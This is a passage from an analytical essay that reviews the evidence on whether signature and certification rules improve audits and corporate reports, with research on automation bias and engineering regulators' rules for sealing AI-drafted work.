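Earlier research has linked high abnormal accruals to fraud and to SEC enforcement, so the measure contains some information. But the residual includes everything the equation leaves out. If the toolmaker stocked up on steel before a price rise, or gave a struggling retailer longer to pay, it could show abnormal accruals with honest books. The measure can also miss or misread fraud. Enron's prepays raised its reported operating cash flow but not its profit, which lowered its accruals, because researchers calculate accruals by subtracting operating cash flow from profit.

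The measure is also very noisy. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' samples, its standard deviation was 8.6% of assets. For the toolmaker, that is $43 million, more than its annual pre-tax profit and over 20 times the $2 million error its auditors would treat as material. If better auditing removed a few $2 million errors, the effect would be hard to detect, even in an average over thousands of companies.

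### Partners who sign: Britain and the Netherlands

Britain required engagement partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the rule, and also compared them with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. In the first year of the rule, abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold that managers are often tempted to reach by adjusting the figures. Auditors qualified more reports, earnings became more informative to investors, and audit fees rose. Carcello and Li concluded that the results were generally consistent with better audits.

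Cunningham and colleagues quote a comparison with other countries in which the abnormal accruals measure fell by 0.041 in a sample of 2,104. For the toolmaker, 4.1% of assets would be $20.5 million, about half of its annual pre-tax profit. This seems a very large effect for a signature. Partners may have become much stricter about estimates, but a change this large is a reason to suspect that something else contributed.

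Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts of British companies had better information after the rule took effect, and attributed part of the improvement to better audits. This supports Carcello and Li's result but is not fully independent evidence, because anything else that improved British accounts in those years would also have helped the analysts.

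The Netherlands also began requiring partners to sign. Blay, Notbohm, Schelleman and colleagues (2014) detected no substantial change in audit quality there, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who do not report how large an effect the Dutch data could have ruled out.

### Partners named on a form: the United States

American firms have had to name the engagement partner on Form AP for audit reports issued since 31 January 2017. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2018) compared the first year of the rule with the year before and found lower abnormal accruals, quicker audit reports and higher fees. They interpreted these results as consistent with the PCAOB's argument that naming partners makes them more accountable.

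Cunningham and colleagues first made a similar comparison. They compared US companies whose auditors signed between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies a year earlier. The samples ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. The study period ended on 29 June because from the next day audit firms also had to name other auditors who had taken part, which would have made the effects of the two changes hard to separate.

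They then added two control groups. One consisted of large and medium-sized companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and kept the recording or transcript online. A search by hand found that only 218 companies in the S&P 1500 index had such an archive in 2016, and 167 of them named the partner. Form AP should have changed less for these companies because their partners were already identifiable. The other group had audit reports signed between 1 July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule took effect.

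Cunningham and colleagues could not use restatements as a measure, because an average of 786 days passed between the start of a misstated period and the announcement of the correction. Instead, they used a formula that predicts the risk of misstatement. For opinions on internal controls, they predicted which companies were likely to have a serious weakness and counted an opinion as wrong if it disagreed with the prediction. This measure is crude, because an auditor who approved the sound controls of a risky-looking company would be counted as wrong.

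| Measure | Compared with the year before | Compared with companies that had already named the partner | Compared with companies audited just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Predicted risk of misstatement | Lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Control opinions that disagree with the prediction | More common | No significant difference | No significant difference |
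| Audit fees | Higher | About 4% higher | No significant difference |

Most of the rule's apparent effect on accruals disappeared when the researchers used control groups, so the decline probably reflected a general trend. A comparison with a third control group, British companies whose partners had signed since 2009, also found no significant effect.

Two results favour the rule. Companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news, than either control group did, though this was the only one of nine dimensions of audit quality to show an effect. Abnormal accruals also fell at some clients with weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued. But the researchers looked for such differences across 11 characteristics of clients and auditors, for four outcomes and two control groups, and about four of these more than 80 tests would look significant at the 5% level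 by chance.

Their result leaves open the possibility that naming partners has some effect. In the comparison with companies that had already named the partner, the 95% confidence interval for abnormal accruals runs from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. For the toolmaker, that is between $9.5 million less and $7 million more. The interval excludes an effect as large as the British one but includes improvements that the toolmaker's investors would care about. Restatements and inspection results for those years have since had time to appear and would make a better test.

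### Why the results differ

Part of the PCAOB's original argument for a signature, in 2009, was that "the act of signing itself" could make partners feel more accountable. Steven Harris, a board member, still preferred a signature in 2015, when he accepted Form AP as a compromise. Form AP does not require the engagement partner to sign anything personally. The lack of a personal signature could explain why Britain gained and the United States did not, but not the Dutch result, because Dutch partners did have to sign.

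The audit firms had a different explanation. They had told the PCAOB that their partners already felt fully accountable because of the firms' own controls and the regulator's inspections. American partners also faced a greater risk of lawsuits than British ones, because Britain did not allow class actions, in which many investors sue together. One more reason to be careful might make little difference to partners who already had several. This argument is plausible, but it came from firms that opposed the rule, and the PCAOB's inspection results show plenty of room for improvement.

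The timing of the British rule is probably the biggest problem. Partners first signed for years ending from April 2009, so the comparison year included the worst of the 2008 financial crisis for many companies. In a crisis, companies write down stock and property, customers pay late, and a model based on normal relationships between sales and accruals predicts badly. Abnormal accruals would tend to fall as conditions settled, whoever signed the audit report. Auditors also qualify more reports when more of their clients are in trouble, and charge more for the extra work.

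Carcello and Li's control companies went through the crisis too, which removes the problem if the crisis affected both groups in the same way and at the same time. But the pound, for example, lost about a quarter of its value in 2008, so British companies with foreign business had unusual figures for a reason their American counterparts did not share. Cunningham and colleagues had no crisis to deal with, and they could check that their groups had followed similar trends before the American rule.

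The same British measures improved again after a different reform, which made auditors write longer and more specific reports. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (2019) reports lower abnormal accruals and fewer companies that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, with no significant change in fees. Both reforms may have worked, for similar reasons, or these measures may respond to other changes in the British economy that the controls do not capture.

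### August 2002 as a natural experiment

The SEC's order of 27 June 2002 gave researchers a clear date around which to study certification. It required the top officers of companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to their recent reports. Griffin and Lont (2003), in *Taking the Oath*, counted 947 companies under the order, of which 695 had to respond by 14 August. Of these, 631 met the deadline, and many of the other 64 had an extension. By the end of the next day, only 334 certifications had fully met the requirements, and the rest needed more analysis or information.

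Most of the remaining problems were minor. On 20 August the SEC reported that, of the 691 companies whose certifications it counted as due, 16 had officers who filed explanations or other statements instead. Only one company, which was in bankruptcy liquidation, had neither filed nor obtained an extension.

If investors doubted companies' accounts, a sworn statement should have raised the share price and a refusal should have lowered it. Researchers test this with abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that its usual relationship with the market does not explain. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no significant reaction among 688 companies, either when officers certified or after the deadline for those that did not. Haslem explained that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager, *FSU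 researcher*). The companies that failed to certify were all either in bankruptcy or having well-publicised accounting problems, which fits his explanation.

Haslem also concluded that certification imposed costs without much benefit. His evidence does not go that far, because an unchanged share price shows only that investors learned little that day. They may have learned little because they already expected the officers to sign. Suppose a company's shares would be worth 10% less if its officers refused to certify, and investors think there is a 2.3% chance of refusal, which is the share of companies in the SEC's count. The price will then rise by only about 0.23% when the officers sign, which is less than most shares move on an ordinary day.

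Griffin and Lont measured the size of price movements, regardless of direction, for 645 companies. Movements were unusually large around the SEC's order, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC's proposal to extend certification to all companies, and filings made on 14 August, but not around filings on other days. The 14 August effect was 0.175 standard deviations. When they subtracted the movement of each company's industry, it fell to 0.125 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. They also criticised Bhattacharya and his colleagues for ignoring earnings announcements that fell on the same days and for including the days under study in their estimate of normal price movements.

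These are reasonable criticisms, but larger price movements do not show that investors found the certificates reassuring. Griffin told the SEC that the movements reflected uncertainty about what the new rules would cost, and that lasting uncertainty could make it more expensive for companies to raise money. The accounting scandals and falling stock market that summer could also have caused some of the movements, since adjusting for the market's average change does not remove a wider spread in the price changes of individual shares.

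### Banks, and bosses with more to lose

Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found a positive reaction among 40 large banking groups, all of which certified in time. Their shares rose by an insignificant 0.2% to 0.3%, relative to other banks, on the day each one certified. The first two, North Fork and Hibernia, certified on 31 July and gained more than 2%. Banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, perhaps because investors now expected them to follow. Each bank's gain on 31 July plus its gain on its own certification day averaged 0.85% to 1%.

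To check her finding, she searched the news for other events and left out banks with a takeover rumour or exposure to a rescue package for Brazil. The result held for the 15 banks that had not filed their quarterly reports on the same day as their certificates. The next 25 largest banking groups, which the order did not cover, showed no gain. Among the covered banks, the gain was larger at those whose assets outsiders would find hard to value, such as banks with a lot of business lending. Investors have more to gain from an insider's assurance when they cannot easily judge the assets themselves.

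The estimate still depends on including the gain on 31 July, a day Hirtle singled out after noticing that early certifiers had gained the most. If refusing to certify would cut a bank's value by 10%, a gain of 0.85% to 1% implies that investors had thought almost one large bank in ten might refuse. That share is high but not absurd for the summer of 2002.

Other researchers have found share-price gains outside banking. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified, which contradicts Bhattacharya and his colleagues' result for the same order. *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification* reports a more positive reaction when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares or sat on more outside boards. Investors may trust a signature more when the signer has more money and reputation to lose, though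 such chief executives may also differ in other ways.

All of these researchers measured what investors believed about the certificates. HealthSouth's officers also swore to false figures that August, so if investors had rewarded every certificate, they would have rewarded a false one. Researchers have to examine the accounts themselves to learn whether certification makes officers more careful.

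### What the rest of the Act changed

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that managers' use of accruals to adjust earnings rose from 1987 until the Act and fell afterwards. Over the same years, their use of "real" methods, which change the business instead of the bookkeeping, fell and then rose. Examples include cutting research spending and offering discounts to bring sales forward. The toolmaker's December discount would be one such method, and its chief executive could truthfully certify a report that explained it. So the Act may have pushed some managers towards methods that are legal but can harm the company.

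The fall in accruals cannot be attributed to certification alone. The Act also introduced inspections of auditors, new rules on internal controls and longer prison sentences for fraud, and Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. The stock-market boom had ended, which reduced the reward for inflating earnings. Certification became mandatory for nearly all US public companies at almost the same time, so there was no similar group of companies without it, and a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes.

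Of the signing rules researchers have studied, the American naming rule is the easiest to separate from other changes, because Cunningham and colleagues found no other auditing standard that took effect with it. It also has the least evidence of an effect. This suggests that the larger improvements after other reforms came partly from whatever else changed at the same time. It does not show that officer certification achieved nothing, because naming someone on a separate form is a much weaker measure than requiring an officer to sign and to evaluate a system of controls.

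The SEC's proposal to exempt more companies from the auditor's opinion on internal controls could help separate these effects. If the SEC adopts it, researchers could compare companies just above and just below the new size limit to learn how much the auditor's opinion adds to the officers' signatures. They would not learn what the signatures do alone, because officers at all these companies would still sign.

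To measure the effect of the signature itself, a regulator would have to require it at some companies and not others, chosen by a method unrelated to how well they are run. In 2005 the SEC ran such a trial on a different rule. It lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share will fall) for about 1,000 companies, choosing every third name from lists ranked by trading volume. Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that abnormal accruals fell at the chosen companies and returned to their earlier level when the trial ended. The PCAOB could test a personal signature the same way, by requiring it for a random half of audits for a few years and then comparing restatements.

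## Experiments on signing and accountability

Psychologists have run randomized experiments on signing, though with students and paid volunteers rather than audit partners. The best-known claim is from Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues (2012). *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* reported that people who signed an honesty statement before filling in a form cheated less than people who signed at the end, as is usual. The researchers' explanation was that signing first reminds people of ethics before they can cheat. Governments around the world tried the idea on their forms.

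### Signing at the top

The first experiment had 101 participants, who solved puzzles for money and then claimed their earnings and travel expenses on a form like a tax return. A third signed a declaration at the top, a third signed at the bottom and a third saw no declaration. The signers declared that they had carefully examined the return and that it was correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Like Tim Cook's certificate, the declaration combined a claim to have reviewed the document with a limit to what the signer knew. The researchers could see how many puzzles each person had solved.

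Psychologists usually report such an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Signing at the top reduced the claimed performance by 1.05 standard deviations in this experiment and by 0.53 in a second one with 60 people. These are very large effects for moving a signature box. With about 34 people in each group, the standard error of *d* is about 0.24, so a difference has to be nearly half a standard deviation to be significant. Any significant effect measured in an experiment this small will therefore be large, even if the true effect is tiny.

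A third study seemed to solve the problem of sample size, with 13,488 customers of a car insurer reporting their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles (10.3%) more than the others, which looked like honesty because drivers usually have a reason to understate their mileage.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 participants. All five of the original researchers joined the project. One experiment repeated the 2012 puzzle study with 1,235 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. It found an effect of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other five found no significant effect either. The team also noticed that the odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000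 miles before the study began, and it posted the data online.

Other researchers downloaded the file and found evidence that the data had been fabricated, which Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published in August 2021. The miles driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, so about as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People often round large numbers when they write them down, but the new readings contained no more round numbers than chance would produce. Among the baseline readings for customers' first cars, half were in a different font and were near-copies of the other half, each higher by less than 1,000 miles. Data Colada concluded that someone had made up the data with a random number generator. The journal retracted the paper that year.

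Only one of the five authors had dealt with the insurer. The file cannot show whether he, someone in his laboratory or someone at the insurer invented the figures. The other four had put their names to data they did not collect. In 2011 one of them noticed that the effect in the file ran in the opposite direction to the paper's hypothesis. The author who had sent the file replied that he had accidentally switched the labels of the two groups, and she switched them back. Like the technician who asked about the Hyatt's rods, she took the oddity to the person whose work was in question and accepted his answer.

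In 2023 Data Colada's *Clusterfake* presented evidence of fraud in the first laboratory experiment too. Given the evidence against both that experiment and the insurance study, and the failed replications, there is no longer any good reason to believe that moving a signature to the top makes people more honest.

Kristal and colleagues left open the possibility that signing has some effect. Their dice-rolling experiment and the original puzzle study found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. An unpublished experiment by the original authors found less cheating among people who signed first than among people who signed nothing, but those authors now question their published laboratory results. Other laboratory studies have found that promising beforehand to be honest reduces cheating.

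Even if such an effect were reliable, it would apply to only some signers. Everyone in these experiments reported on their own performance and knew the truth. Benjamin Borgers was in the same position when he certified audits he had not done, and so were HealthSouth's finance chiefs. A reminder about ethics would not have helped Enron's directors, who did not understand the deals they approved.

### Naming the auditor

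An experiment on investors suggests how naming an audit partner could put pressure on her. According to CPA Practice Advisor, participants chose one of five companies to invest in. One, US Technologies, had much better results than the others but shared its audit firm with a company that had received bad news. When participants saw only the audit firm's name, about 77% chose US Technologies. When they also saw that the two companies had the same partner, about 63% did.

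Some investors therefore held one client's trouble against another client that was doing well. That could be sensible if a partner's failures tend to cluster. It also gives her a strong reason to prevent failures, because each one could cost her other clients money, but it gives her a reason to keep a failure quiet too, since correcting one client's accounts would hurt the rest.

Naming partners could also make them more cautious without making them more accurate. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) reports that after American firms had to name their partners, auditors gave more warnings that a client might not survive, and more of those warnings turned out to be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 weak companies will fail, and an auditor warns about 150 companies, of which 60 fail and 90 are false alarms. If she becomes more nervous, she might warn about 250 and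 catch 75 failures, but she would raise 175 false alarms. She catches the 15 extra failures only by lowering her threshold for a warning, and she is no better at telling which companies will fail. To catch more failures with fewer false alarms, she would need more evidence about each company.

### Answering for the result or for the method

An employer or regulator can hold someone accountable for how a piece of work turned out, which psychologists call outcome accountability, or for how she did it, which they call process accountability. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which can require an innocent executive to return a bonus, is a fairly pure case of outcome accountability. Examples of process accountability include the auditor's file, California's questions about engineering decisions, and New York's case against Thomas Reilly over his paperwork.

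Psychologists have often found that process accountability leads to better judgment. People who expect to explain their reasoning have a reason to think carefully, whereas people judged only on results may concentrate on defending what they have already decided. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, expected outcome accountability to work better when people check the work of AI. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants on what they call AI complacency, the tendency to skip checks on AI output. In the last experiment, participants resolved a warranty claim with the help of an AI system. Complacent participants were less inclined to trust wrong output when they were accountable for the outcome than when they were accountable for the process.

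Le and Kunz suggest that people who answer for the process may settle for following the prescribed steps and mistake this for a real check. BF Borgers is an extreme example, where the paperwork satisfied a procedure but no real check had been done. Le and Kunz's result is more a warning about checklists than about process accountability in general, since they define process accountability as adherence to guidelines. An engineer, for example, can't get through California's questioning by showing that she completed a form.

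Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested the effect of a different kind of attention to method, in this case attention to how often people follow AI advice. He recruited 220 people online to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After each choice they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. He paid everyone $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct, and told them the result in a short video call. Half of them knew beforehand that the call would also cover how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant.

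That half switched less often, by 4.5 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They had no financial reason to look independent, and they would probably never see Almog again. They were also 55% more likely to report discomfort about the call. The review covered one visible feature of their method, and they changed that feature in a way that made their results less accurate. If a manager judged reviewers by how often they overruled an AI system, the reviewers would probably overrule it more, including when it was right.

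### Checking automated advice

In Almog's experiment people used the AI too little. Most research on automated aids has been about people relying on them too much, which psychologists call automation bias. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the aid against better evidence.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the monitor was fallible and that their gauges were always right. The monitor stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It gave a wrong instruction on another six, and students who had it followed an average of 3.92.

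The students with the monitor still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. They followed it even though they underrated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. This suggests that lowering people's opinion of an AI system may not be enough to make them check it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people who had to answer for their performance made fewer errors when using automated aids. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites their experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. A smaller experiment also suggests that accountability helps. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either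 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more, but that finding came from a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. The audit firms had made a similar argument against naming partners.

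Le and Kunz's experiments show how hard it is to separate the effect of feeling accountable from the effect of being told to check thoroughly. In the first, participants played marketing staff and approved or rejected four social media posts that an AI system had written for a clothes shop. Two posts were wrong, one claiming that the shop never closed and the other promising free shipping on every order. The researchers told some participants to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the rest that basic checks were enough and no manager would look at their decisions.

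People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept the two wrong posts. The same pattern appeared among 160 retail workers who checked an AI summary of customer feedback. But feeling less accountable had no significant link to accepting wrong posts apart from this route through complacency. Participants also rated their own accountability and complacency, and the analysis used their accountability ratings instead of the instructions they had been randomly given. This loses much of the benefit of randomising, because careful people may report both more accountability and less complacency whatever instructions they receive.

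In another experiment by Le and Kunz, about a customer refund, feeling unaccountable was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complex and participants also imagined having other urgent work. The link was weak or absent in the other three combinations of task complexity and competing work. Someone who reviews complicated AI output all day, under deadlines, is in the situation where the link was strongest.

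*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate is an AI system than when it is a colleague. In its first experiment, participants imagined approving loans with an AI system or a colleague, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, it is good news for anyone who wants a human to answer for AI work. But participants gave these ratings after the loan had gone wrong, so the ratings don't show whether they would have checked the application more carefully beforehand.

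The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. In most sign-off procedures, rejecting work also takes more effort than signing it, because the problem has to be explained and the work redone. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance partly to the incentives in the usual way of combining human and AI decisions, and reports that changing those incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results.

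### Short tasks and small stakes

These experiments lasted minutes or a few hours, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. Higher stakes would probably make people check more carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) partly supports this. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker bias or none. Expertise and stakes changed together, so the comparison cannot show which one reduced the bias.

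The experiments also left out most of what makes signing off difficult. No participant supervised staff, dealt with a client who wanted a quick approval, or signed for months of other people's work. Some experiments showed participants fixed AI output. Shaw, who studies "cognitive surrender" to chatbots, argues in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that researchers should instead let people decide when and how to consult a live assistant. That design suits studies of people who work alongside AI, but fixed output is closer to what a final reviewer receives.

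Errors were also far more common in these experiments than a reviewer would hope to find in practice. Half of the social media posts were wrong, and so was the single AI-written email in a later experiment. If one AI-written analysis in 200 contained a serious mistake, a reviewer could approve sound work for weeks before encountering it, with no reward for checking during that time. Skitka's simulation came closest to such a low error rate, with a dozen faulty prompts among 100 events, and only one student with the monitor avoided every error of commission.

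## Reports on AI-made work under the existing duties

Engineers already seal documents that AI systems drafted, and the bodies that oversee engineers have begun to decide how much checking such a seal requires. The most detailed attempt is Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. The board judged two documents that the same engineer had drafted with AI software, and reached a different result for each.

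### One engineer, two documents

Engineer A, as the board calls her, is an environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence in her writing. A client hired her to write a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site she had observed for over a year, and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. The supervisor who used to check her drafts had retired, so she turned to newly released AI software that she had never used.

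For the report, she entered the client's information, refined the result with a few prompts and received a first draft. She checked its key facts against journal articles and searched online for its phrases to check for copying. She made small changes, marked the report as a draft and sealed it. The client found the introduction exceptionally polished and said the report read as if two people had written it.

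She produced the plans in much the same way but gave them only a cursory review, adjusting some elements to suit the site. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

The board decided that the report had stayed under her direction and control, because she had reviewed it as thoroughly as she would probably have reviewed an intern's draft. It still faulted her for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out citations to technical authorities. The board also found that she had not maintained responsible charge of the plans. She was allowed to use the drafting tool, but she had to verify its output properly before sealing it.

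The confidentiality finding is weaker than the others. The board reasoned that uploading information to open-source AI software was much the same as making it public. But open-source means that anyone can obtain the program's code, and an engineer who runs such a program on her own computer discloses nothing. The board was right if the engineer in its case used a public online service, as its wording suggests.

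### NSPE's definition against NSPE's opinion

The opinion quotes NSPE's position that review after the fact is not responsible charge. The board relied on this position when it condemned the plans but did not apply it to the report, although the engineer also checked the report after the software had written it.

The main difference between the report and the plans was how carefully she checked them at the end, and under NSPE's definition a careful check at the end is not enough. Arguably she took part in the report from the start, since she selected the information and prompted the software, but she also supplied the information for the plans and altered the result.

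Content may be a better reason for treating the report and the plans differently. Anyone can check a statement about how a chemical is manufactured against published papers, whoever wrote it. The client's remark about two authors also suggests that the software wrote the polished background while the engineer wrote most of the groundwater analysis, which needed her judgment. Plans consist of design decisions, and the finished drawings don't show which alternatives the software passed over. A sensible rule would let an engineer adopt AI-written background after a thorough check but require her to take part in design decisions as they arise. The board's two findings fit that rule, though the board did not state it.

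The board also said responsible charge includes critical discussion, mentorship and professional development, which it said AI cannot replicate. Taken literally, this would rule out sealing anything an AI system had drafted, because an engineer cannot mentor software. The board's practical advice was less strict. It said an engineer should set the guidelines and constraints for a solution, challenge the AI's output, and accept it only when she understands it and is satisfied that it meets professional standards.

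The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. The board reasoned that the software had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit, but then concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client unless their contract required it.

### A tool or an unlicensed subordinate

Most regulators call AI a tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) likens it to other software. Licensees must review its output for completeness and accuracy and may not use it on projects outside their existing competence. The board decided its existing rules were adequate.

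NCEES took a similar view in a position statement on AI, one of the decisions of its August 2025 annual meeting (NCEES, 2025). The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces the full text for licensees, with a warning that Idaho has not made it law. The statement describes AI as a tool that assists professional judgment and does not replace it. Under it, engineers are expected to check AI output independently before using it, and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it.

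Whether an AI system is classed as a tool or a subordinate could affect the result of a case. If it is a tool, an engineer who uses it has prepared the drawings herself, as she would with a calculator, and no question of supervision arises. If it is more like an unlicensed subordinate, she needs responsible charge of its work, and the ruling that excused Bruce Bird would not cover her.

AI drafting software shares features with both conventional structural software and junior engineers. Conventional software applies a documented method to inputs that the engineer chose, and the same inputs normally give the same answer. An AI system that turns a site description into a layout makes choices that a junior engineer would otherwise make. But a junior engineer can visit the site, remember why he moved a pipe and tell his supervisor that something worries him, and he has a career to protect. ASCE's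 *Policy Statement 573* (2024) makes the related point that AI cannot be held accountable.

Calling AI a tool settles who is to blame, because nobody can shift responsibility onto a tool, but it is a poor guide to how closely the engineer should supervise the AI. NSPE's board compared AI to an intern when considering supervision. That comparison is a useful minimum, but it fails if the engineer gives the software the trust that a good intern earns over several years.

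The position for architects is less settled. According to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*, the national council of architects' licensing boards also regards AI as a tool and insists that the architect remain in responsible control. But the council plans to reassess whether its tests for responsible control suit AI.

### Reproducing the output without AI

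The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has set a more demanding standard. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer to be able to reproduce the output independently of any AI program. She must also control all the data that goes in, supervise work in progress as well as the final product, and keep records of inputs, outputs and validation.

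"Capable of reproducing" most plausibly means that the engineer has the skill and data to do the work herself and reach an equivalent result. An engineer who can size a beam by hand meets that test even if software sized the one in the drawing. The phrase could also mean producing the identical document, but that standard would be impossible to meet for most AI-made drawings, because two competent engineers would rarely draw the same layout.

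On the second reading, the standard can still apply at any scale, because it concerns what the engineer could do, not what she has done. It excludes an engineer who asks an AI system for a type of design she has never learned. But it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice an error in a particular drawing.

Suppose an engineer works 1,800 hours a year, and an AI system gives her 60 sets of foundation plans that would each take 100 hours to design without AI. She could reproduce any one of them, but reproducing them all would take 6,000 hours. If she spent the year redoing 18 chosen at random, and three of the 60 contained a dangerous error, she would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all three. An audit partner can tolerate some undetected errors because a small misstatement in one customer's balance does not make the accounts misleading, but one dangerous foundation can cause harm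 even if the other 59 are sound.

She doesn't always have to redo a design to check it. Confirming that a given foundation can carry its load is much quicker than finding the cheapest foundation that can. If checking took 10 hours per set, she could check all 60 in 600 hours. That would probably catch most errors in strength, but she would catch a misread soil report only if she went back to the report herself. North Carolina's requirement that she verify the input data is therefore at least as important as the one about reproducing the output. Its requirement that she supervise work in progress is harder to meet when the software finishes a set in minutes.

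Engineers' ability to reproduce an AI system's results may also decline. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study for engineering firms, warns that AI is changing how engineers develop professional judgment. An engineer who never learned to size beams by hand, for example, may be unable to reproduce a result that an AI system produced.

### Newfoundland's alternative

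PEGNL, the regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, relies more on testing and records. In its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), it expects engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers, vary the inputs, and look for conditions in which it fails. PEGNL accepts that full verification may not be practical for tools built on large language models, because users can't inspect how they work. In those cases, engineers must review the output more closely and show that they considered the supplier's record and the tool's known limits.

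This resembles an auditor's test of controls, in which good results justify some reliance on the system. Even after good test results, though, PEGNL requires an engineer to verify AI-generated designs and calculations independently, by "traditional methods or professional judgment". Allowing professional judgment could make the requirement lenient, since an engineer who only looked at a drawing might claim to have used it.

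| Body | Check before relying on AI output | Records | Telling the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Review for completeness and accuracy | No AI-specific requirement | No AI-specific requirement |
| NSPE | At least as much scrutiny as human work | Technical citations | Advisable when AI plays a significant role |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Ability to reproduce the output without AI | Inputs, outputs, methods and validation | No AI-specific requirement |
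| PEGNL | Independent verification, with tests of the tool | Tool, version, role, sources and validation | Required when AI materially influences the work |

PEGNL warns that engineers who fail to follow its guidelines could face discipline, and its complaints committee will look for evidence of these steps. An investigator could examine that evidence even if the engineer could not explain how the software reached its answer.

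### The national council in 2026

NCEES has not gone beyond its 2025 statement, which asked state boards to develop their own guidelines or rules. Its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), prepared for the August annual meeting, lists no motions on AI. One motion would define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control" of the document, but it does not specify what control over software involves. NCEES's law-enforcement committee scheduled a June webinar on AI in engineering, including how investigators could use AI.

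Some people within the system doubt that responsibility alone is enough. Monica Gilmore, executive director of Mississippi's licensing board, wrote about AI-assisted design in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). She noted that engineers answer for whatever they seal, then asked, "Is that accountability enough?" She did not answer directly but thought that anyone who uses AI should verify the information it provides.

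The ACEC Research Institute found much more agreement. It interviewed 21 people, including engineering executives, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials, and every group said that engineers remain responsible for their work. The institute chose participants for their experience and cautions that the interviews do not measure opinion across the profession. Agreement about who is responsible also doesn't show whether engineers check AI output.

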